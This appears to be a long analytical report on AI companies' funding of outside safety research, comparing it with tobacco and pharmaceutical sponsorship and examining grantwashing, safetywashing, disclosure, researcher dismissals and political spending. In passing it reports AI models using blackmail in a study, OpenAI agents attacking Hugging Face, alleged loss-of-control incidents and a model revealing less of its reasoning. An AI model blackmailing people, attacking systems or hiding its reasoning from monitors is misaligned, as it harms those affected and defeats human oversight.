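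Researchers who study the 2023 White House commitments face a similar problem. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 study, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. Some of those companies surely do protect their weights but hadn't described how, so a low score can reflect a lack of disclosure as well as neglect.

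Scoring disclosure is sensible because it gives companies a reason to publish more and spares researchers from guessing. But a company could score well on safety research with a few papers by its own staff, while a $5 million grant to a university would add nothing to a company's score until somebody disclosed it. OpenAI's high score is good evidence that it publishes more about its conduct than most of its competitors, but it doesn't show what happened to the other half of the Superalignment money.

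## Whether company funding changes research findings

Even a grant too small to show much about a company's commitment could change the research it pays for. A company can affect which questions researchers ask, how they design their studies, which results they publish and what they avoid saying for fear of losing support. This influence is hard to detect because it doesn't require anyone to falsify data.

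### How the influence works

A company can shift a field's findings just by choosing whom to fund. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) call this "industrial selection" in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. Suppose, for example, that 100 laboratories each publish one study a year testing an AI model for dangerous behaviour. Half use a strict test that finds danger in 60 percent of models, and half use a lenient one that finds it in 20 percent, so 40 percent of all the studies report danger. If a company's grants double the output of the lenient laboratories, the figure falls to 33 percent, although no laboratory has changed its test. Something similar happened in cardiology, where drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. The funding often made those scientists prominent.

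A company's influence on a study's design can look like a technical choice. In a study of how Facebook benefits people's well-being, Meta's researchers used a lenient threshold for statistical significance, accepting results that chance alone would produce up to one time in ten. For a study of the 2020 American election, Meta and its academic partners used a stricter method, which corrects for testing many outcomes at once. Leaving Facebook appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 percent. This result passed the usual threshold before the correction and failed it afterwards, but it would still have passed the threshold Meta used in the well-being study. The correction is good practice, and the problem is that Meta used a looser standard when it studied Facebook's benefits.

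Companies can also publish selectively. Facebook employees reported that banning several key accounts at once had reduced hate speech. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed, though some of the company's measures presumably have.

Self-censorship is the hardest effect of funding to measure, because nobody can count the papers that researchers decided not to write. Sponsors have punished universities in a few documented cases. Imperial Tobacco stopped supporting an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after students there helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor, as Abdalla and Abdalla recount in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020).

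### Evidence from medicine and nutrition

The best evidence comes from studies of drugs and medical devices. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with others. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The table gives the main results as risk ratios, where 1.27 means that the outcome was 27 percent more common among sponsored studies.

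| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Conclusion agrees with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |

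If half of the independent studies favoured a product, the first ratio would mean that about 64 percent of the sponsored studies did too. Cochrane rated the evidence for that ratio as moderate-quality and the evidence on conclusions as low-quality. The figure on harms is too uncertain to show anything.

The sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments about as fairly as the other studies did, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that standard checks for bias could not explain the difference in findings. One possible cause is the choice of comparison, because even a well-run trial can't show whether a competitor's drug is better if it doesn't test that drug. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials in which most of the industry-funded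 ones compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug.

Some of the gap may be innocent, since companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work. But that wouldn't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often.

Evidence from nutrition research seems to conflict. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a 2007 analysis by Lesser and colleagues, in which studies funded entirely by industry were seven times as likely to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites an analysis by Rao in which industry-funded work had only 3.2 percent more positive findings. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and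 research outcomes* found no statistically significant link in 67 trials of infant formula with probiotics and similar ingredients.

Part of the disagreement comes from how people measure the effect. In the infant formula trials, 32 of the 40 funded by industry (80 percent) reached a positive conclusion, compared with 7 of the 11 with other declared funding (64 percent). That ratio of 1.26 is close to Cochrane's, though the sample is too small to rule out chance. Leaving out the neutral and unclear trials and comparing the odds of a positive rather than a negative conclusion gives a ratio of 4.6 from the same data. The difference behind the sevenfold figure may therefore be smaller than it sounds.

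The evidence on research topics is broader but less precise. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) describes a review led by Alice Fabbri that found 36 articles on how companies influence what researchers study. In 19, industry tended to favour research on products and activities that companies could sell. Seven drew on internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries, which had promoted research that supported their policy positions and protected them from lawsuits. The other ten covered researchers' experiences and views, and linked industry funding to a shift towards applied work with commercial uses.

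Fabbri and colleagues also examined projects sponsored by food companies. About 40 percent concerned physical activity and 10 percent concerned highly processed food. Exercise does affect health, so the studies of it could all be accurate, but a reader who saw only those studies might conclude that lack of exercise matters more than what the companies sell.

### The tobacco industry's research council

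In 1954 John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, and the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. Researchers had recently linked smoking to lung cancer. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded the companies that funding science would serve them better than shunning it, because the funding would amplify the sceptics and create controversy. In a full-page statement in more than 400 newspapers, the companies called people's health "a basic responsibility, paramount to every other consideration".

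By 1986 the council claimed to have spent more than $130 million on independent research, which had produced nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Distinguished scientists advised the council, but Abdalla and Abdalla report that the people who controlled the money, usually lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. Most of the funding went to work unrelated to tobacco's effects on health, such as the basic science of cancer. Some went to studies of other possible causes of lung disease, including keeping birds as pets. Much of this was good research, and the companies used it in court. At a 1990 liability trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the council had supported.

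Brandt argues in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (2012) that the tobacco industry's strategy depended on creating conflicts of interest between companies and academics. A federal judge found "overwhelming evidence" that the companies had broken racketeering laws (California Healthline, *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*).

Lawsuits in the 1990s made public more than 70 million pages of internal tobacco-industry documents, according to *The ‘snowball effect’*, a study of alcohol-industry funding. Such documents revealed how the companies had shaped research on second-hand smoke, according to *The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study*. For most of the council's existence, outsiders saw large grants, respected universities and thousands of papers, as they would have if the companies had been sincere.

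### Studies of AI research

No study appears to have isolated the effect of company funding on findings about existential risk. Existing studies count financial ties, topics or citations, mostly in other areas of AI.

In the best-known count, Abdalla and Abdalla looked up 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 49 who had published on the ethics or fairness of AI since 2015, 19 had received direct funding from a large technology company, 14 had not, and the funding of the other 16 was unknown. The study reports a share of 58 percent, but that covers only the 33 known cases, so the share for all 49 could be anywhere from 39 to 71 percent. If past jobs and student funding count too, 32 of the 33 professors for whom there was enough information had a tie to such a company.

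These figures show how common company money is but don't measure its effect on anyone's conclusions. In the same data, 58 percent of all AI professors with known funding had received company money, so the companies do not seem to have singled out ethicists. The study covers only four elite universities and counts any award at any point in a career. It also treats professors' published CVs as complete, although some awards may be missing.

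Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, the median industry-funded paper received 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. If company-funded work is biased, the bias could have more influence than the work's share of papers alone would give it. But the citation gap may exist simply because companies choose researchers who are already widely cited. The data end in 2022, before most of the developers' grant programmes existed.

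Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, sorted by topic 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and six universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and left most work on bias to universities. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers on generative AI and 6 percent of the universities' dealt with high-risk matters such as medical use, misinformation and persuasion. The study covers papers the companies wrote themselves, not outside research they funded.

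The technical slant may have causes other than company money. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about studies with human participants. On average, respondents rated lack of time and funding as the biggest obstacles. One interviewee had abandoned a study that would have cost about $300,000, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Technical researchers also valued human studies less than social scientists did. The field might therefore prefer experiments on models even without developers' funding. Several interviewees distrusted research from companies with something to sell, but their distrust doesn't show that the findings are biased.

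A better test would compare papers from proposals that narrowly won company funding with papers from similar proposals that narrowly missed it. Readers who didn't know which papers had company funding could judge whether each paper's conclusions went further than its results. The Alignment Project's winners and the shortlisted applicants it turned down would be a natural sample, though a small one, and companies supplied only part of the project's money.

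### How far the tobacco comparison holds

Tobacco companies wanted research to show that their product was harmless, and they did not publicise the link between smoking and cancer. AI developers' interests are less obvious, because some of them publicise the worst dangers of their technology. The heads of three developers signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Anthropic's fellows published the study in which AI models used blackmail.

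The usual reply is that such warnings can be good for business. Calling a technology dangerously powerful may attract investors because it implies that the technology is very capable. Rules designed for extreme risks could be easier for a large developer to follow than for a small competitor. Research on future catastrophes may also draw attention away from harm that products do now. Tobacco companies did something similar when they promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer, a real danger that did not come from their products.

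Some evidence supports the reply. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' choice of topics to both commercial incentives and concern about existential risk, and note that lawsuits over present harms have not led to much research on those harms. Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in some of their papers, according to leaked documents, so at least one developer has managed its researchers' message as companies ordinarily do.

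But the universities neglected many of the same present harms, even though they didn't have the same products to protect. Warnings about extinction also encourage governments to regulate the companies that issue them. And if such warnings were mainly a way to impress investors, Anthropic would have had good reason to feature them in the filing for its stock market listing, but that filing mentions existential risk only briefly. The reply shows that a warning doesn't prove sincerity, but not that developers invented the danger or exaggerate it for profit.

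Separating the kinds of finding a grant might produce makes developers' interests easier to predict. The judgements in the table are estimates, not results from a study.

| Finding | Likely effect on the developer |
|---|---|
| Future AI systems could cause a catastrophe | Mixed, because it makes the technology seem powerful but invites regulation |
| A new safeguard works well | Helpful, because it supports release |
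| The developer's current model is dangerous | Harmful, because it may delay or restrict a product |
| No known method could control a much more capable system | Harmful, because it strengthens the case for stopping |

If company funding biases this research, it will probably make safeguards look better than they are, but it may not make the danger look smaller. The closest tobacco parallel is the industry's promotion of filters, rather than its denial that smoking causes cancer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues list cigarette filters among the partly effective remedies whose benefits industry has exaggerated, and the judge in the racketeering case ordered the tobacco companies to stop describing cigarettes as "light" or "low tar". A partial safeguard for AI could reassure people in the same way.

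The comparison with tobacco has other limits. Tobacco companies privately accepted the evidence that smoking caused cancer while publicly disputing it. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause extinction, so honest researchers disagree without industry encouragement. Philanthropists also provide most outside funding for AI safety, so a researcher whom the companies reject can apply elsewhere. That helps less when the research requires access to an unreleased model.

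### Disclosure

The simplest remedy is to make researchers declare their ties to companies, but many don't declare them. Social media research offers a comparison, since Google, Meta and Microsoft also fund academics in that field. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 articles and found that 49 percent had a recent tie to a platform company that was covered by the journals' rules, while only 20 percent disclosed one anywhere in the text. Among the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42 percent had such a tie. The definition of a tie is broad, since it includes having written a paper with a company's employee, but the journals' own rules determined how recent a tie had to be.

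*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a prominent article on AI regulation did not disclose the business affiliations of 5 of its 17 authors. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research.

A funding declaration is also of limited use if it only names the sponsor. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* found that of 95 trials of cholesterol-lowering statins that declared industry funding, only 20 explained the sponsor's role. In AI, a full declaration would cover computing credits, model access, fellowships and shares as well as cash, and would state whether the company helped choose the research question.

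Even then, readers would know that a paper might be biased but not by how much. The BMJ and several other medical journals go further and refuse research funded by the tobacco industry, according to Tobacco in Australia. A similar ban on developers' money would do more harm, because it would exclude useful work such as tests of whether models can help someone make a biological weapon. Abdalla and Abdalla suggest a compromise, with strict financial independence for people who study technology's effects on society and looser rules for those who work on technical problems. Research on existential risk often involves both kinds of work, since building a safeguard is a technical problem but deciding whether it is good enough to justify releasing a model is a question about effects on society.

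### Blind review

A company would find it harder to favour friendly researchers if it judged proposals without seeing applicants' names. But it could still choose the topics, and in a small field it could often guess who wrote each proposal.

Registered reports are more promising. A journal reviews the plan for a study before the results are known and agrees to publish it whatever the outcome, so an unwelcome result can't lead to rejection. This works only if the company hasn't already seen the results. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warned in 2025 that a company could analyse its own data first and then decide whether to propose the study. It could also change the product during the research. Meta used 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the 2020 election research, and the academic papers, as first published, did not mention them. An AI developer could likewise adjust a model's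 safeguards during an outside test.

Hiding the sponsor's name from a journal's reviewers could do harm, because they would lose a reason to ask why the researchers chose those comparisons. The Cochrane review suggests that sponsored medical research can pass the standard checks and still favour the sponsor. Reviewers may also have ties to companies. About 30 percent of the reviewers named in the social media articles had recent links to the companies.

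### Pooled funding

Pooling money from several companies isn't enough to make the funding independent. The backers of the Council for Tobacco Research pooled their money, but they all had the same interests and kept control of the grants. A pool offers more protection from company influence if some of its funders have different interests and people outside the companies choose the projects. Abdalla and Abdalla raise the possibility of letting companies give only to national funding bodies or university departments, which is close to how the Alignment Project works.

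There is a little evidence that mixed funding reduces the funder's influence on findings. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* compared trials funded only by industry with trials funded partly by industry. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92 percent of the industry-only trials and 80 percent of the jointly funded ones. But the jointly funded trials may have tested less promising treatments, and 80 percent is still high.

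If every developer gave through the same fund, a researcher who offended its managers would lose access to all the companies' money, so several funds with different managers would be safer. Even a researcher with a secure grant from a public fund might soften a paper to keep access to a developer's models.

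## The charge that the funding mainly buys reputation

Some critics think a company gets most of the benefit of a grant once journalists report it, whatever the researchers later find. The fullest version of this charge concerns research unrelated to existential risk. In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms* (2025), J. Nathan Matias and Avriel Epps, university researchers who study technology's effects on people, criticised an OpenAI programme that offered up to $2 million for outside studies of AI and mental health. They use "grantwashing" to mean committing "a pittance" to research that will fail because companies hold back the information and resources it needs.

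### The case against the mental-health grants

OpenAI offered $5,000 to $100,000 per project, while the median research grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918 in 2024. Good studies of mental harm need large samples, access to patients and support for participants at risk. Matias and Epps expect cheap studies to be inconclusive. Other researchers then have to clear up the confusion, while a company that wants to avoid liability benefits from the uncertainty.

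OpenAI also withheld its records of how people use ChatGPT, which in Matias and Epps's view would have helped researchers most. The timing made matters worse, because OpenAI announced the programme a week after its lawyers had argued that the company was not to blame for the death of a California teenager. By Matias and Epps's account, ChatGPT had encouraged the teenager to commit suicide.

Matias and Epps also worry that taking the money damages trust in scientists. In their own projects, grieving families refused to talk to any scientist who took money from the companies the families blamed. If a court later asks a grantee for expert testimony, somebody will question the grantee's integrity, even over $5,000. Matias and Epps cite the precedent of Meta, which in 2019 announced $50,000 grants to six scientists studying Instagram and well-being. According to a recent court ruling in Washington,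 Meta's leaders were meanwhile pressing in-house researchers to change their work to limit the company's liability.

Much of this criticism holds up. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) gave applicants 18 days and had an internal panel choose the winners. OpenAI received more than 1,000 proposals, and its $2 million would pay for only 20 grants at the $100,000 maximum. But it also asked for modest work that a grant of that size could cover, such as research on slang that its safety filters might miss. That work shouldn't be compared to a large clinical study. Matias and Epps also predicted failure before OpenAI had chosen any projects.

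OpenAI's later programmes address part of the criticism. Its 2026 grants for research on teenagers are worth up to $1 million, well above the institute's median, but OpenAI offered no usage records with them. Teams in its $2 million child-safety network from November can publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026).

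### Which objections apply to existential risk

Critics often treat a grant that is small for the company as if it were too small for the work. When the Alignment Project grew to £27 million, DIGIT called the sum a rounding error next to the trillions going into AI development. That is a fair criticism of the companies' priorities, but it doesn't show that the research will fail. The project's average award is about $600,000, close to the median at the American mental-health institute, though the institute's figure may cover only one year of a longer grant. Many alignment experiments also need no patients or other human participants, so a small team can get a clear result for much less money.

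The complaint about withheld data applies fully to some projects and hardly at all to others. Researchers need the developer's help to study whether training taught an unreleased model to deceive people, but they can do mathematical work on the theory of control without it.

Conflicts of interest matter here because legislators ask extinction researchers how dangerous AI is, not because those researchers have to win the trust of bereaved families. If every expert had taken a developer's money, lawmakers would have no independent witness. The field is not in that position, because philanthropists supply most of its funding.

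Matias and Epps propose a remedy that would suit existential risk well: AI companies would give 3 to 5 percent of their annual research budgets to independent safety science. The idea comes from Alondra Nelson, who modelled it on the Human Genome Project's spending on ethical, legal and social questions. Anthropic spent an estimated $5.93 billion or more on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, and 3 to 5 percent of that would be about $180 million to $300 million. A fixed share would also make the timing of the funding less suspicious, because the company would owe the money whether or not it was in trouble.

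### How safetywashing differs

Grantwashing is easy to confuse with "safetywashing", which means presenting an improvement in what AI can do as progress on safety. A company can safetywash without giving anyone a grant. For example, it might release a larger model and announce that the model is safer because it scored better on an "alignment" test, even though the test mostly measures competence.

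In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how often safety tests have this weakness. They combined each of 26 chat models' results on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into a single capability score, then checked whether models with higher scores also ranked higher on safety tests. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, a conversation test then common in alignment research, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so these two "alignment" tests were hardly distinguishable from capability tests.

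A safety property can still be important when the correlation is high, since a model has to be fairly competent to follow instructions at all. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a test good. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, and researchers have built many new tests since.

The two problems can occur together. A company might pay a university to raise a model's score on a test like MT-Bench and count the payment as safety funding. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety test report its correlation with capability, and funders could require this of their grantees.

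### Motive, effectiveness and displacement

People who accuse a company of buying reputation often argue that it wants good publicity, that the research achieves little, and that the grant takes the place of regulation or costlier safety measures. Each of these claims can be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The motive is reputational | Internal messages linking the grant to bad press; payment from a publicity budget | Substantial gifts that the company never publicised |
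| The research is ineffective | Inconclusive studies; methods that nobody uses | Results that others reproduce; tests that developers or governments adopt |
| The grant displaces something better | Lobbyists citing it as a reason not to legislate; cuts to internal safety work | Company support for binding rules; steady or rising internal safety work |

A company's motive for funding research doesn't determine whether the research is useful. The virology test that the AI Safety Fund paid for would measure whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work even if every company behind the fund had cared only about headlines. A sincere donor can also waste money on a bad project. Matias and Epps think grantwashing does harm whether or not OpenAI's leaders intend it, so their case doesn't depend on motive.

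Displacement is the most serious of the three claims because it would make even good research harmful on balance, but it has the weakest support. Matias and Epps argue that policymakers push less for regulation when companies seem to be regulating themselves, but they don't name a bill that failed for this reason. Proving it would take evidence of what legislators were told and what they would otherwise have done.

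### Three replies

Defenders say that useful research stays useful whatever the company's motive. This is true of any particular result, and it is a good answer to someone who objects only to the motive, but the motive can also affect which research gets done. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that companies have incentives to prefer solutions that improve their finances. ARM Fund has an interest in making this argument because it raises money for independent research, but the argument is sound.

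*When There's no Fun in Funding*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, describes a similar problem in technology ethics, where externally funded research tends to help society adapt to a new technology without examining whether the technology is desirable. For existential risk, the neglected question would be whether to build much more capable systems at all.

Another reply, for which there is some evidence, is that public giving puts pressure on rivals to match it. According to thezvi, Sam Altman's promise to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI was a response to Anthropic's. OpenAI and Microsoft also joined the Alignment Project seven months after Anthropic and Amazon, though the British government may just have asked them to. But companies can match a rival's announcement more easily than what the rival provides, and OpenAI's first agreements gave evaluators less access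 than Altman had promised. Once every developer gives, grants also no longer show which ones are committed, for the reasons given in Spence's model. Researchers would still have more money, which probably matters more than what the grants show about commitment.

The third reply is that if researchers refuse the money, the work may not get done. The Alignment Project turned down most of its applicants, so money was short. Yet some organisations refuse company funding. METR has never accepted it and won't take donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses a lot of free model credits. The AI Now Institute, which focuses more on AI's effects on society than on existential risk, has refused corporate donors since 2022, according to Longterm Wiki.

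Refusing AI companies' money can make hiring harder. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR must compete directly with these companies for staff. Its rule on donations from their employees will cost it more as Anthropic's staff start to give away their shares. METR can afford this because its reputation attracts philanthropists and governments. An unknown graduate student with one offer of funding is in a much weaker position, and it would be harsh to blame the student for taking it.

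### Timing, persistence and unwelcome findings

Three OpenAI programmes are recent and well documented enough to test for signs of a reputational motive: the Superalignment Fast Grants of December 2023, the $7.5 million gift to the Alignment Project in February 2026, and the Safety Fellowship announced in April 2026.

A grant announced soon after bad press is weaker evidence of a reputational motive than it seems, because OpenAI is so often in the news. Suppose a damaging story about the company appears once a month, and an observer distrusts any grant announced in the following week. About 23 percent of randomly chosen dates would look suspicious. With three grants, there would be a 55 percent chance that at least one looked suspicious, even if OpenAI ignored the news when choosing the dates.

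The fellowship looks worst on this test, because OpenAI announced it hours after The New Yorker published its investigation of the company. The Next Web reports that, according to the investigation, OpenAI had stopped listing safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. When the journalists asked to meet researchers working on existential safety, a company representative asked what they meant and said it was "not, like, a thing." That reply fits poorly with a programme for outside safety researchers, though the representative may have been badly informed.

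OpenAI announced the Fast Grants a month after its board tried to dismiss Altman and backed down after a staff revolt, so the company had reason to seek goodwill. But the Superalignment team was publishing its first major paper at the time, which is enough to explain the date. Werner (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK-Led Global Coalition to Advance AI Safety Research* that OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project coincided with the AI Impact Summit in India. A summit guarantees publicity, but governments also save announcements for such occasions. According to crypto.news, OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team the same month, which lends the charge some support.

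Records that predate an announcement can rule out a suspicious explanation for it. ITPro reported that OpenAI named its four outside assessors in the same week that California sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI had said publicly on October 9, five weeks earlier, that it was finalising such contracts, so the lawsuit didn't prompt them.

Whether a programme lasts is better evidence of commitment than when it starts, since a company that wanted only headlines would have little reason to continue once attention had moved on. The Fast Grants do badly by this measure, as they apparently had no second round. By May 2024, only three of the ten people who had contributed to their announcement, apart from administrative and communications staff, still worked at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. It is too early to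 judge the gift to the Alignment Project. OpenAI calls the Safety Fellowship a pilot, so the test will be whether it continues after the first group finishes in February 2027. Anthropic's fellowship already does better, as it has run since March 2025 and grown, although its value for recruitment would be reason enough to keep it.

There is less evidence on how OpenAI treats grantees who embarrass it. Nine of *Safetywashing*'s twelve authors worked at the Center for AI Safety, which received grants from OpenAI's nonprofit in 2023 and 2024. The paper criticised AI companies for treating "alignment" as a safety priority when the standard tests for it largely measured capability. OpenAI's money didn't prevent the criticism, but nobody has shown whether OpenAI noticed the paper or what it did about later payments.

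METR takes no fee, but its experience is more revealing. Its report on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents caused national alarm, and OpenAI still invited it back in November. But the new terms were narrower than METR had proposed, and Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team. The invitation shows that OpenAI does not punish every critic, but if it welcomed criticism, it would have let METR choose its own people.

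### The October 2026 dismissals

A company that pays outsiders to study catastrophic risk should also treat its own safety researchers well. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni was working on an agreement among companies to keep AI models' reasoning readable by people, and Wang had signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

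Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, gives the most detail. On September 1 a news site claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigated the leak. Balesni says the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, the outside researcher who had helped METR, of being the site's source. The investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt denies leaking anything.

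OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces the company's full statement, which refers to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, without saying what it was. OpenAI also says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

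The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation for their firing. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the proposal before sending it to him. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. The spokeswoman said the access itself was not a problem.

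Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its model designs, and Anthropic also tells its staff not to share model architectures with METR. OpenAI had also tolerated blunt public criticism from the three. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so. But all three worked on outside oversight or on limits to AI development, and nobody outside OpenAI can examine its most serious allegation. Transformer also notes that OpenAI reportedly dismissed two Superalignment researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, so safety staff have some reason to see a pattern.

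The researchers sent their letter to the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, among others. The committee could read the investigation file and say whether it supports the dismissals, without publishing anything confidential. Until someone independent does this, the dismissals should count somewhat against OpenAI, but they don't prove that it punishes dissent.

The effect on outside research is clearer than the motive. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. If they are, some of the research OpenAI pays for will be worse, even if OpenAI was right about the leak.

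### Political spending

Election spending is the most direct evidence about displacement, because it shows what kind of regulation a company and its leaders want. In the 2026 midterm elections, two networks of super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums, opposed each other on AI policy.

Leading the Future, which favours light federal regulation, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). The biggest named donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million together with his wife, Anna. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, helped to fund Public First, which favours stricter rules.

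NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54M | More than $63M |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8M against him | $15M for him |

Leading the Future spent more to defeat Bores, who wrote New York's AI regulation law, than OpenAI gave to the Alignment Project. Bores lost. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that the Brockmans made $50 million in political donations over the election cycle, mostly for Republican campaigns. That is nearly seven times OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project.

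This was the Brockmans' own money, so it is evidence about one of OpenAI's most senior leaders, not about the company's budget. A person can also believe that AI is dangerous and prefer one light national law to fifty state laws. But for critics who suspect that research grants are meant to make regulation seem unnecessary, Brockman's donations are stronger evidence than anything about the grants themselves. Brockman has since become more cautious. In September 2026 he backed out of giving another $25 million, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which cites The New York Times.

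Anthropic's support for Public First is better evidence of commitment than a research grant of the same size would be. A company unconcerned about catastrophe has little reason to spend money promoting laws that would restrict its own products, unless it expects the laws to hurt smaller competitors more or wants to look responsible to a worried public. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, so calling for strict rules was also good publicity. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the super PACs changed tactics when they met a backlash from both parties. Reputation will be a much less likely explanation if Anthropic keeps funding efforts to pass strict rules when they are unpopular, or when a particular bill would delay one of its own models.
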